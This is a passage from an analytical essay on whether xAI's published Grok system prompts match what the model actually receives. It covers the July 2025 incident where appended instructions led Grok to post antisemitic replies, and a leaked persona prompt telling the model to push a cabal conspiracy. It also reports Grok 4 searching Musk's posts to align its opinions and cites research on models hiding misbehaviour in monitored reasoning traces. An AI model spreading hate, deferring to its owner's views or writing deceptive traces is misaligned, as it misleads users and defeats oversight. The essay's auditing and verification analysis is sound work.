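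Each premise can fail while the others hold. A company could publish an accurate prompt and also insert a hidden note with every search result. It could disclose every word it adds and still have a model that learned a slant in training. Some readers raised these doubts immediately. One Hacker News commenter objected that nothing proved "these are the (only) prompts being used", which challenges premises 1 and 2. Babuschkin seemed to accept part of the criticism. When someone called for openness about the other mechanisms that control Grok's answers, he replied "Good point", according to The Decoder.

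Even if all this is true, defenders of publication have a good argument. The system prompt is the part of a chatbot that is easiest to change in secret and easiest for outsiders to understand. If a company publishes its prompts, an owner who wants a slanted answer has three unattractive options. He can put the instruction in the published prompt, where journalists will read it. He can keep a second, secret prompt and rely on every engineer who knows about it to stay quiet. Or he can have the slant trained into the model, which is slower and may have side effects. Publication therefore makes the easiest method of manipulation riskier, though it doesn't make manipulation impossible.

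The published history also lets outside researchers run a model with and without a disputed line and measure the difference. If the model turns out to have received other instructions, the company has made a false statement that people can check, which damages it more than breaking a vague promise of "truth-seeking" would. These benefits require only that premise 1 hold most of the time and that premise 3 hold for at least some serious cases, as it apparently did for the edits of February and May 2025.

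Neumann and colleagues list several reasons for companies to keep prompts secret, including that users who know the rules may find ways around them and that competitors could copy the work. Secrecy only partly works, because people extract prompts anyway and share them in popular collections. AI World's *System prompts and what they tell us about the chat* (2026) reports that extracting them has become harder. Companies could withhold information that helps people misuse a model and still publish instructions about politics, the media or the company's owner.

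How much publication reveals also depends on how much a company writes in its prompts. In July 2025, xAI's four official prompts averaged about 3,200 characters, or roughly 500 words, while Anthropic's nine averaged about 11,700, according to Neumann and colleagues. A year later, AI World put Claude Fable 5's prompt at around 25,000 words, including tool instructions, and found that SpaceXAI still kept Grok's minimal. A short prompt is quick to check, but it leaves more of the model's behaviour to training, where premise 3 is weaker.

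### Do people want to read prompts?

Premise 4 has two parts, that someone reads the prompt and that readers can act on it. Neumann and colleagues studied what ordinary users want to know about system prompts and how they want to find out. They gathered 1,309 prompts from company publications and popular GitHub collections and sorted the contents into seven topics, such as safety, communication style and the AI's role. They then surveyed 109 people, showing them real examples from the prompts, including some by xAI and Anthropic, and asking about benefits, risks, disclosure and control.

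About 68% of participants definitely wanted some disclosure, and another 21% wanted it in certain situations, such as when an AI gives medical or financial advice. The other 11% did not want it at all. Most participants supported disclosure despite its risks, with 73% accepting that publishing prompts could harm security and 40% accepting that people could use them as a political weapon. Participants also worried about slanted prompts. When they divided 100 points among ten possible risks, they gave the most to biased worldviews, an average of 16.4.

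These results come from a small group with an interest in the subject. Participants rated their own knowledge of AI at 62 out of 100 on average, 44% used AI at least daily, and only 12% had never suspected that system prompts existed. A random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about six percentage points on the 89% who wanted some disclosure, but people who use AI less might answer quite differently. The survey measured what participants said they wanted after system prompts were explained to them, and did not measure whether they would read a system prompt.

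The grok-prompts repository doesn't closely match the preferred forms of disclosure. The most popular times for disclosure were the first use of a product (60%), an update (55%) and whenever the user opens the settings (55%). The complete prompt was the most popular format at 27%, just ahead of a summary at 23%. A GitHub repository offers the complete text, but Grok's users have to know that it exists and look for it. By August 2026, about 4,400 GitHub accounts had bookmarked grok-prompts, whereas X users used the reply bot millions of times a week.

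Most users don't need to read the files if a few competent people do. Most shareholders don't study a company's accounts but rely on analysts and journalists to notice when something is wrong. Premise 4 is plausible if prompts have such readers, as they did in July 2025.

### The "politically incorrect" line

Over the weekend of 4–6 July 2025, xAI added a line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, as long as they were well substantiated. The Verge soon found it on GitHub, along with a new line about media bias, and reported both in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI education nonprofit CivAI, compared the new prompt with the previous version for Fortune (2025) and dated the change to Monday 7 July. He explained that xAI had previously warned Grok not to defer automatically to the media, but now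 told it to assume the media was biased.

This was a clear improvement on May, when nobody outside xAI ever learned the wording of the edit to Grok's prompt. In July anyone could quote the exact words, compare them with the earlier version and ask xAI to justify the change. They could also see that xAI itself had published the instruction, which made it harder to blame on a rogue employee.

But it did not lead xAI to remove the line in time. The company deleted the line late on 8 July, after the bot had praised Hitler that day. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick, a senior fellow at the American Immigration Council, pointed out the deletion on Bluesky, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. The public record was therefore more useful for investigating the change than for preventing harm.

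The early readers also could not tell how serious the problem was. Fortune's article described a rightward tilt, with examples including an answer that recommended "needed reforms like Project 2025", a conservative plan for the US government. The instruction required claims to be substantiated, and a careful model could have followed it without posting anything antisemitic. Readers can learn from such a line what the company wants, but they have to test the model to find out what it will do.

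The later edits show that xAI had not abandoned the idea behind the deleted line. On 12 July, three days after the deletion date recorded on GitHub, xAI added that Grok's response "can be politically incorrect" if well substantiated, and that Grok was not afraid to make fair criticisms. The new wording permits politically incorrect responses, whereas the old wording encouraged them. Readers could notice this difference only because GitHub kept both versions, and they could not stop xAI from bringing the idea back.

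xAI had invited the public to comment on every change, in a statement quoted by IT-Online, but it never promised to follow the advice. In October 2025 xAI's GitHub page showed 46 open issues, which are questions or complaints, and 25 proposed edits that it had neither accepted nor rejected. Some of these may have been jokes or spam, and employees may have read them without replying. Still, outsiders seem to have had more influence through the press than through the comment system. A journalist can embarrass a company into removing a line, at least if the results are bad enough.

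Press attention depends on xAI publishing prompt changes quickly. In July 2025, reporters found the disputed lines within days because xAI had put them on GitHub. If xAI added a similar line for Grok 4.6 without updating the repository, reporters would have to extract the text from the model, as users did in February 2025, and then convince the public that it was genuine.

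## Whether the published prompt is the one in use

xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts but gave outsiders no way to confirm that the files on GitHub were the text the model received. The first two premises of the argument for publication depend on the files matching that text.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Premise 1 requires the published prompt to be faithful, meaning that it is the same text as the deployed prompt. Premise 2 requires it to be complete, meaning that the company adds no other wording of its own to the model's input. The injected text *c* consists of *k*, which the company wrote, and *e*, which comes from elsewhere, such as users' posts and search results. The published prompt is complete when *k* is empty.

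Either property can fail without the other. Suppose a company publishes a neutral system prompt and deploys exactly that text, but its search software attaches a note to every set of results about speed cameras, saying that motorists' groups are the most reliable source. The published prompt is faithful but incomplete. If the company then moves the note into the deployed prompt and leaves the neutral version on GitHub, the user gets much the same slanted answer, but now completeness holds, because nothing else reaches the model, and the published prompt is no longer faithful.

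Companies add such text for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a feature that keeps the model working until it reaches a goal or runs out of budget. Willison found in April 2026 that the feature relies mainly on two extra prompts, which the software adds at the end of a turn. Both are in Codex's public code, but someone reading only the system prompt would miss them.

A published prompt can also stop matching the one in use because nobody updates it. In September 2026, SpaceXAI's GitHub page listed the last update to grok-prompts as 18 November 2025, so nothing new had appeared for almost ten months. That date is slightly earlier than the one the Future of Life Institute gives.

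### Sixteen hours in July 2025

The antisemitic posts of July 2025 are the best-documented case of a gap between the prompt in the repository and the one Grok received. On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* reported that the lines about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims appeared on GitHub at 7:01 p.m. Eastern time on Sunday, and cautioned that xAI might have made other changes that it had not made public.

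On 8 July, the reply bot claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot as a "radical leftist" celebrating the deaths of white children in the Texas floods. It tagged an account that appears to have had nothing to do with her, pointed out the surname Steinberg and added, "Every damn time, as they say." When users asked what that meant, it replied with stereotypes about Jews. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced what seems to be the video in the screenshot to a TikTok post from 2021, four years before the floods. Another user asked which historical figure would best deal with "this problem", and Grok chose Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game *Wolfenstein*. According to an xAI statement that Willison quotes, Grok 4 later picked up the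 name again from web searches for its own surname.

Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI apologized late on Friday 11 July. The company traced the problem to an update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday 7 July. The update changed a "code path upstream of the @grok bot", meaning software that handles the bot's input before the model receives it, and unintentionally added retired instructions to that input. xAI said the fault was independent of the underlying language model. The instructions stayed active for 16 hours, until the company switched the bot off at about 3:13 p.m. on Tuesday. Staff had noticed the bad replies that morning, at least three hours before the shutdown.

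*Groks instructies*, a Dutch web page with a copy of the full statement, lists eleven appended instructions. Most look harmless, such as replying in the language of the post and admitting when an answer is a guess. To find out which ones mattered, xAI ran ablations, tests in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see whether the behaviour changes. They blamed three lines:

- Grok should "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
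- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
- It should reply "just like a human", keep the exchange engaging and avoid repeating what the post had already said.

According to xAI, these lines led the bot to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever opinions users had already expressed in a thread, including hateful ones. By this account, a small amount of company text, *k*, made the answer depend much more on strangers' posts, *e*, so a thread full of neo-Nazis would get a neo-Nazi reply.

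This explains the replies that users goaded Grok into well, but it is less convincing for the Nazi references that, as Engadget notes, Grok sometimes made without prompting. It also can't explain the slanted answers that users had apparently collected before Monday night, such as the recommendation of Project 2025, although the lines published on Sunday might. Only the public bot seems to have gone wrong, which supports xAI's account. *No Grok No*, a post from that week by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, relays reports that the private version of Grok behaved normally, as it would if the fault were in software that only the public bot used.

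### The line that was not in the repository

On 12 July, Willison pointed out that the line about offending people who are politically correct did not appear anywhere in the GitHub history of xAI's published prompts. xAI itself considered that line a main cause of the posts.

xAI called the instructions "deprecated", which implies that it had used them before, but it did not say when. If it retired them before it promised to publish its prompts on 15 May, their absence from the repository broke no promise. If it was still using them after that date, the published prompt had been wrong for longer than 16 hours. At least one of the eleven, the instruction to be "extremely skeptical", had been public since May. The retired set therefore looks like a relative of the published prompt, perhaps an older draft or a version for another feature.

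The published prompt was either unfaithful or incomplete, depending on where the software put the text. Musk blamed "a system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. A regression is an update that brings back an old fault, so his phrase suggests that the system prompt itself had changed and the published copy was unfaithful. xAI said in its statement that separate code had appended the instructions, in which case the published prompt may have been accurate but incomplete. Users would not have noticed the difference, but it affects the choice of remedy, because a company can synchronise its prompt file perfectly and still miss text that another program adds later.

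The repository also misled people looking for the cause. On 10 July, Willison guessed that the published lines about media bias and politically incorrect claims had caused the problem, and NPR reported that the behaviour appeared to stem from the weekend's instructions. Two days later, Willison added a correction to his post. His guess was reasonable, since the lines were new, public and about the right subject. But people may blame a suspicious published line for behaviour caused by text that nobody outside the company has seen.

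The published changes may still have contributed. Mowshowitz doubted that the "politically incorrect" line alone could have had such an effect, and was confident that it would not have in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. His post quotes Wyatt Walls, whose screenshots had exposed the February edit, as noting that xAI had made a much larger change two days earlier, which removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. xAI deleted the "politically incorrect" line from the bot's prompt on the day it switched the bot off, so the bot's later recovery doesn't show which text had caused the hateful replies. xAI's ablations could show this, but the company did not report in its statement how often the bot produced hateful replies with and without each line.

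The exact mix of causes does not matter for premises 1 and 2, however. By xAI's account, its most widely seen product ran for 16 hours on instructions that were not in the public files. The company apparently did not intend this, and its staff did not notice until the next morning. The published files did not give outsiders a reliable copy of the bot's instructions, even though xAI had good reason to want the bot to follow them.

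### Products with no published prompt

Another apparent breach, from the weekend of the apology, turned out to be much less certain. A subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, a version that costs $300 a month and spends longer on each answer, asked it to show its system prompt. It said it couldn't. The subscriber asked whether this was because the prompt explicitly told it not to, and Heavy answered "Yes." Willison relayed the report and contrasted it with Babuschkin's statement that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected.

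Willison then added in two updates that the refusal might have been a display bug, because Grok's prompt apparently contains formatting tags that the website failed to show correctly, and another user had gotten Heavy to print a prompt in a different format. But Heavy might also have printed the regular Grok 4's prompt after finding it in a search. Willison concluded that it was impossible to tell, because xAI discloses so little about how Heavy produces its answers. Heavy's "Yes" doesn't help either, because the question suggested the answer.

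His second update points to a problem with using extracted prompts to check published ones. Once a company has put its official prompt online, a model with a search tool can recite that text even if its instructions don't contain it. So a match between the extracted and published prompts is weak evidence that the published one is in use. A mismatch is more informative, but the model may have invented the difference, as Grok may have done in May.

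In August 2025, Grok's website revealed a larger gap when it accidentally exposed the prompts for AI personas including a doctor, a therapist and Ani, a romantic anime character, according to 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas*. One persona was a "crazy conspiracist" who spent a lot of time on the message board 4chan and sincerely believed what it said. Its instructions included convincing users that a secret global cabal controls the world and asking follow-up questions to keep them engaged.

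Someone who picks a conspiracist persona from a menu presumably expects a performance, so its instructions are less deceptive than a hidden line in the main assistant's prompt. They are still striking from a company whose published prompts emphasise truth-seeking. The known contents of grok-prompts do not include the personas' instructions, and outsiders seem to have learned about them only through the leak. Users learn nothing about a company's other products from one product's prompt, even if that prompt is accurate and complete.

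Grok Build, the company's coding agent, is a more encouraging case. SpaceXAI released its code on 15 July 2026, after users discovered that the tool could upload an entire folder from their computer to the company's storage. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, found the main system prompt in the code, along with another for sub-agents, which are copies of the model that handle parts of the main agent's task. Only the sub-agent prompt includes an instruction not to reveal its contents to the user, a difference Willison found odd. The instruction achieves little when anyone can open the file, and it may be left over from an earlier version, but it is hard to reconcile with Babuschkin's position that users should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok.

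The release goes further than grok-prompts because it includes the program that puts the model's input together. SpaceXAI's *Grok Build is Now Open Source* (2026) says readers can see how the tool works "from context assembly to tool-call dispatch", and *k* enters during context assembly. Users can compile the program and connect it to a model on their own computer, so they can be sure which instructions it sends. If they use SpaceXAI's model instead, the company's servers could still add a prefix after the request arrives. The code runs to 844,530 lines, which few people will read. SpaceXAI released it in a single batch, so Willison could not see how the prompts had changed over time.

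Outsiders have much less information about Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model has written since October 2025. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, describe its edit logs as "the only substantial public window" into how the system governs its content, which implies that the instructions for writing articles are not public. The logs are also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March 2026, the site relabelled many accepted suggestions as rejected, including several whose changes were still in the articles. For the article on the actress Prunella Scales, nine of ten edits approved in launch week are now marked as rejected.

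Researchers can measure political slant in a model's writing without seeing its instructions. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared the biographies of 1,614 American politicians with those on Wikipedia, using a program that estimates whether the author of a sentence supports conservatives or liberals. Nine in ten Republican biographies read as more conservative on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, but only about half of the Democratic ones did. Politicians with more conservative voting records had articles that read as more conservative, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of their supporters. It might do so because of an instruction, its training or its choice of sources. A published prompt would at least show whether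 there was an instruction.

### Publication, fingerprints and secure hardware

The simplest improvement is to publish the prompt automatically, as Willison recommended after the July posts, so that the public history shows when each version went live. Software that copies only the prompt file would miss anything that other programs add afterwards. Copying the finished input just before the model receives it would include those additions, but the software would have to remove users' messages and personal details before publishing it.

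Some companies may not want to publish a prompt immediately, for example because it describes an unreleased product. They could publish a cryptographic fingerprint instead. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a text of any length into a short string of characters, and even a one-letter change to the text gives a completely different string. Before deploying a prompt *s*, the company picks a random number *r* and computes

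*h* = H(*s*, *r*)

where H is the hash function. It posts *h* in a public log that records the date and does not allow deletions. Months later, it releases *s* and *r*, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the result matches the logged fingerprint, the company has not rewritten the text in the meantime. The random number prevents outsiders from discovering the prompt early by guessing likely wordings and hashing each one.

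Changing even one word of a prompt changes its fingerprint. xAI's July statement gives the notorious line once as "You tell like it is" and once as "You tell it like it is", which would produce different fingerprints. Prompts that vary with the date or the user's device would need a fingerprint of the template rather than of each finished text. The larger limitation is that a fingerprint proves only that a text existed on a certain date, so a company could log a harmless prompt every week and run a different one.

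Hardware attestation is meant to close that gap. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the server's owner cannot easily inspect or alter. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. A user's app can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with the published code's. If the protected program contains the prompt and assembles the model's input, the user has good evidence of both faithfulness and completeness for that reply.

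Attestation is much harder to set up than a public folder. Outsiders need the program's source code and must be able to rebuild the program exactly. Every component that can add text has to be inside the protected area or feed into it in a way outsiders can check, which is difficult for a bot that draws on X's posts, search and user profiles. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. An attested system could still give slanted answers, but the company could no longer lie about the instructions behind them without breaking the hardware's protection.

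### Detecting a change from the answers

Unlike all these methods, a black-box audit does not need the company's cooperation, because it uses only the questions auditors send and the answers they get back. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) tested a method for detecting when a provider has changed a model's instructions on political or religious subjects. They adapted it from Prompt Detective, which Levin and colleagues developed to find out whether someone was using a proprietary prompt without permission.

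The method works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a subject and writes a few open-ended questions. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five for each experiment. One of those for Grok asked whether schools should emphasise national pride or past injustices.
2. The auditor asks each question several times and stores the answers as a baseline. Repetition is necessary because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed.
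3. Later, the auditor asks the same questions the same number of times.
4. An embedding model, a program that represents the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, converts every answer into a vector. The auditor averages the old vectors to get μ₁ and the new ones to get μ₂.
5. The auditor computes the cosine similarity of the two averages, *T* = (μ₁ · μ₂) / (‖μ₁‖ ‖μ₂‖). It is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction and lower when they diverge.
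6. To see whether *T* is unusually low, the auditor mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two equal groups and computes the similarity again. Repeating this many times shows how much similarity varies by chance.
7. The p-value is the share of these random splits with a similarity of *T* or less. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

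If, for example, only 3 of 1,000 random splits gave a similarity as low as the real one, the p-value would be 0.003 and the auditor would raise an alarm. The auditor shuffles the answers to each question separately, so an answer about schools never replaces one about religion.

For their Grok 4 experiment, Kröger and Barkett took the system prompt from xAI's repository and wrote a second version with a conservative Christian worldview, including an instruction to prioritise answers in line with traditional values and "Judeo-Christian ethics". They then made 50 comparisons, each between two batches of answers. The prompt changed between batches in 37 comparisons and stayed the same in 13. The method classified all 50 correctly. The average p-value was 0.000 when the prompt had changed and 0.615 when it had not.

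Other experiments added a single biased sentence to a short, generic prompt. When the sentence gave the model a religious outlook, the method classified 95% of pairs correctly for two OpenAI models and 98% for Claude Sonnet 4. Another set of prompts told the model to believe in a conspiracy theory but not to say so. Accuracy was between 98% and 100%, even though the questions were about general subjects such as inequality and education rather than the theory. This is encouraging because a company trying to influence its users would probably also tell the model to be discreet.

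The detector's perfect score on Grok came from a narrow test. All 37 changed comparisons used the same edit, which changed several lines in the same direction, so the result gives little evidence about whether the detector would catch a subtle change to one line. Thirteen unchanged pairs are also too few to measure the false alarm rate. If one unchanged pair in five set off an alarm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in thirteen. Kröger and Barkett supplied both prompts themselves, so they tested the detector and not whether xAI was using its published prompt.

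The method also can't distinguish an edit that slants Grok's answers from any other change. Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference. On X, the day's news could also produce one by changing the posts Grok retrieves. With a threshold of 0.05, an auditor who ran one test an hour would get more than one false alarm a day on average, even if nothing changed. A threshold of 0.001 would reduce this to about one every six weeks, but the auditor would need more answers to detect a small edit.

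Another weakness of the audit is that it treats the first batch of answers as normal. The Grok prompt that Kröger and Barkett used as their neutral baseline included instructions to assume that the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. An auditor who started with that prompt would notice if xAI removed those lines, but would never flag the lines themselves.

Prompt Detective's original purpose suggests a more direct test of premise 1. An auditor could put the published prompt into the API, ask the same questions there and in the consumer app, and compare the answers. A clear difference would be a reason to ask xAI for an explanation, but it would not prove that the published prompt was false, because the app and the API may use different models, search settings or prefix prompts. Finding no difference would not prove a match either, since a small or narrowly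 targeted instruction might not affect the answers to the chosen questions.

### Applying the checks to May and July

The table shows what each method would probably have revealed if it had been running in 2025. The May entries assume that someone had changed the bot's prompt, as xAI said.

| Check | May 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic copy of the prompt file | The wording and the time of the edit | Probably nothing about the retired lines, which other code appended |
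| Automatic copy of the finished input | The wording and the time of the edit | All eleven retired instructions |
| Dated fingerprint of the prompt file | That the prompt had changed, but not how | Probably nothing about the retired lines |
| Hardware attestation | A mismatch with the published prompt | A mismatch, if it covered the upstream code |
| Black-box audit | A large shift on many subjects | A shift soon after 11 p.m. on Monday, with no new published edit to explain it |

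The entries for May hold only if whoever made that edit could not have switched off automatic publication or fingerprinting. They had already gotten around xAI's review process, so they might have gotten around these safeguards too. A system that blocks any prompt without a public record from reaching the model would be safer than one that only publishes a copy.

A black-box audit would not have depended on xAI's controls. It would hardly have been needed in May, since users noticed the change within hours without any statistics. It would have been more useful for detecting an edit limited to questions about South Africa, but only if the auditor had thought to test that subject.

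According to xAI, Grok copied the tone of hostile threads, so an auditor who asked polite questions in July might never have seen it praise Hitler. But the retired instructions also told Grok to leave out links and citations and to write like a human, which would probably have changed its answers on any subject. An hourly audit could therefore have raised an alarm during the night, when the repository showed no new edit. The alarm would not have identified the problem, but it would have given xAI a reason to look several hours before its staff noticed the posts.

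An audit cannot recover the wording of an instruction, and researchers need that wording to reproduce the incident. Kröger and Barkett wanted to use the May edit as a real example of a biased prompt, but they had to write their own because xAI had never released the text of the edit.

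## Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, and by the next day people had noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion before giving its own. Users could read the model's instructions but found nothing in them to explain this. Two months earlier, xAI had said that an instruction had changed Grok's answers, but it never released the text of that instruction.

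### What users saw

Jeremy Howard, an Australian entrepreneur and AI researcher, asked Grok 4 which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine and told it to answer in one word. Grok 4 gave 64 citations, 54 of which referred to Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics*. That count comes from a single answer, so it doesn't show what share of Grok 4's citations usually referred to Musk's views.

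Willison heard about this from Howard, bought a month's subscription for $22.50 and reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. He typed, "Who do you support in the Israel vs Palestine conflict. One word answer only." The reasoning trace began by noting that Grok had no personal opinions but was built to seek truth, and that a search might help because the topic was controversial. Grok then searched the web for Musk's stance on the conflict and sent this query to X:

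`from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Gaza OR Hamas)`

The first part of the query limits the results to posts from Musk's account. According to the trace, Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence", and Grok was checking whether his views would "guide the answer". The two searches returned 10 web pages and 19 posts, and Grok answered "Israel".

The technology site TechCrunch also asked Grok about US immigration and abortion, and Grok searched for Musk's views both times. Its immigration answer included a section on its "alignment with xAI Founder's views", according to Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion*. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok did not search for his views when TechCrunch asked for the best type of mango.

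When the news agency AFP asked Grok, "Should we colonize Mars?", it looked up Musk's latest posts about Mars and presented his opinion as its main response. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) also describes Howard's question about the New York mayoral election. Grok checked the polls and found that Musk's recent posts did not mention the race, but it still judged the candidates by his opinions. It warned that policies of the Democrat Zohran Mamdani, such as a $30 minimum wage, "could conflict with Elon's vision". But in most of AFP's tests, Grok did not cite Musk.

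When an X user called @wasted_alpha asked the same question as Willison, word for word, Grok gave the opposite answer. It searched X for posts from its own account, found none on the subject, and then searched the web for "Grok AI stance on Israel Palestine conflict". After collecting 40 web pages, it answered "Palestine".

The same user also found that the result could change if the question began "who should one" instead of "who do you". When Willison tried this, Grok did not keep to the one-word limit. It ran three web searches and two X searches, then wrote a long reply with a table of arguments. The table's last column, headed "Balanced/Substantiated Reality", was closer to Israel's position in all four rows, so Grok could lean towards one side even when the question did not ask for its own opinion.

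### The instructions Grok displayed

Grok readily printed its system prompt when Willison asked for it. According to his copy, Grok should respond to controversial questions by searching for "a distribution of sources that represents all parties/stakeholders". The copy also contains the lines about media bias and "politically incorrect" claims that xAI had added to the reply bot's prompt the weekend before. It contains no mention of Musk by name and no instruction to agree with xAI. Willison also asked for the search tool's full instructions and again found no reference to Musk. The copy of the prompt may be incomplete, since another programmer commented that it lacked the tool descriptions.

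Other lines in the prompt may have made the searches more likely. One described Grok as able to analyse individual X profiles, and another encouraged "deeper and wider searches" of X, including searches based on specific users' posts. Combined with the advice to distrust the media, these lines made one person's posts a natural place to look for an opinion, although they did not name a particular person.

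### Four explanations

The table sets out four possible causes and what each would lead an outsider to expect.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Hidden instruction: xAI told Grok to consult Musk, in text that outsiders did not see | Searches on every subject the instruction covers, until xAI removes it |
| Trained deference: post-training rewarded answers that agreed with Musk | Agreement with Musk under many different prompts, even with search turned off |
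| Inference: Grok knows that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and uses search to work out what it should think | Searches mainly when a question asks for Grok's own view, and fewer if the prompt no longer names xAI |
| Imitation: text on the web portrays Grok as Musk's mouthpiece, and the model plays that part | Behaviour that follows Grok's public image, and that another model might copy if told it was Grok |

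A hidden instruction doesn't fit the evidence well, although it is the simplest explanation. An instruction to consult Musk about politics should have worked whether the question began "who do you" or "who should one". An instruction limited to questions about Grok's own opinion should still have worked in the run that ended in "Palestine". In the trace of that run, Grok referred to guidelines about diverse sources, which are in the displayed prompt, but not to any about Musk. Someone who wanted Grok to follow Musk discreetly would also have been careless to let the trace show his name.

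However, the visible prompt cannot rule out a hidden instruction. xAI had just blamed the "MechaHitler" posts partly on a line that Willison could not find in its published prompts. Grok's reply to AFP that consulting Musk was "not a default or mandated step" does not rule one out either, because Grok had given contradictory answers about its instructions in May.

Willison's best guess was that Grok inferred whose views to search for. Its prompt states that xAI built it, and the model can identify xAI's owner, so when someone asks for its opinion it may look for the owner's. This would explain why the word "you" mattered so much, and why Grok sometimes searched for its own past statements instead. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, offered a similar explanation in an Associated Press report published by the Daily Herald, *Musk’s latest Grok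 chatbot searches for billionaire mogul’s views before answering questions*. She thought Grok treated "Who do you support?" as a question about whom xAI's leaders support.

The Mars question fits this explanation less well because it isn't a request for Grok's opinion, but Musk is such a prominent advocate of settling Mars that a thorough search might lead to him anyway. The mayoral election is harder to explain this way. Grok found that Musk's recent posts did not mention the race, so it had no stated opinion to adopt, yet it still tried to work out what he would want.

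Knowing who owns a company is not a reason to agree with the owner. A newspaper reporter knows who owns the paper but doesn't check the owner's posts before giving an opinion. Grok's inference must therefore have relied on a disposition in its weights to side with its maker. Post-training may have rewarded agreement with Musk directly, or a more general habit, such as staying consistent with the company, that accidentally produced this disposition. The July observations don't show which of these happened.

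If training did create loyalty to Musk, it was probably recent. *Is Elon Musk a good person?* (Morris, 2025) reported that in January 2025 an earlier version of Grok answered that he was not, citing misinformation and labour practices at his companies. Such stories also make it harder to explain Grok's behaviour as imitation of its reputation. By July the web contained many complaints that xAI had built Grok to serve Musk, but also reports that it kept contradicting him, so a model that imitated its reputation could have either deferred to him or contradicted him.

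Grok 4 probably searched for Musk's opinions because of an inference it made, combined with some trained tendency to side with xAI. The displayed prompt contributed by naming the company and encouraging searches of individual accounts.

### How far to trust a reasoning trace

Without the traces, users would have seen only the word "Israel" and might never have suspected that Musk's posts were involved. But a trace mixes records of actions with the model's explanations, and the records are much better evidence. The query `from:elonmusk` shows what Grok searched for. The model generated the sentence about Musk's influence, which may not give the real reason for the search.

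Researchers can test such explanations by adding a hint to a question, such as a note attributing an answer to an expert, and checking whether the model's explanation mentions the hint. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed the hint without mentioning it. Researchers can also cut the reasoning trace short or insert a mistake into it, then check whether the final answer changes. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) argues that if such changes make little difference, the trace is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer.

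Models can also settle on an answer before their written reasoning shows it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compares when a model internally commits to an answer with when that answer appears in its trace. Across nine models with public weights and seven sets of problems, the two often did not match, most commonly because the model kept reasoning after it had committed. The models were fairly small, and the problems were reasoning benchmarks rather than political questions. But if Grok did the same, it may have settled on "Israel" before it read any of Musk's posts. Someone with access to the model's input could check by replacing those posts with ones that took the opposite side.

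Traces are more reliable in some circumstances than in others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more honest about hints than models that do not reason before answering. The hints tested only whether the model would defer to someone else's suggestion, which is fairly close to Grok's case. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites work from 2025 suggesting that traces tend to be accurate when a model needs the reasoning to complete the task. Grok had to search to find out what Musk had posted, but it could have picked one word without reasoning.

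The July traces are therefore strong evidence that Musk's posts entered Grok's input and weaker evidence that they decided its answers. A trace that doesn't mention Musk is even weaker evidence that he had no influence, because the model may leave out something that influenced it. Training can make such omissions more likely. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which models whose reasoning was monitored during training learned to write harmless-looking traces while misbehaving. If xAI had penalised Grok for mentioning Musk in its traces, the model might have learned to leave out his name while still deferring to him.

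### xAI's explanation and the July fix

xAI first responded in a developer's comment inside the system prompt, which The Decoder reported on 13 July. According to the comment, forming preferences from the public statements of Grok's developers, particularly Musk, was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI". The comment also promised "a fix to the underlying model".

Two days later, xAI gave an explanation close to Willison's guess. It said that when a user asked "What do you think?", Grok reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion but, knowing it was Grok 4 by xAI, searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to "align itself with the company". xAI could examine the model and its training data, so its account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But xAI did not publish any evidence or explain why Grok would align itself with the company.

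The same statement described a problem with Grok's surname. Grok doesn't have one, so when users asked for it, the model searched the internet and picked up "MechaHitler" from a viral meme based on posts in which the @grok bot had called itself that. Both problems began when a user asked about Grok itself and the model looked for the answer in other people's writing.

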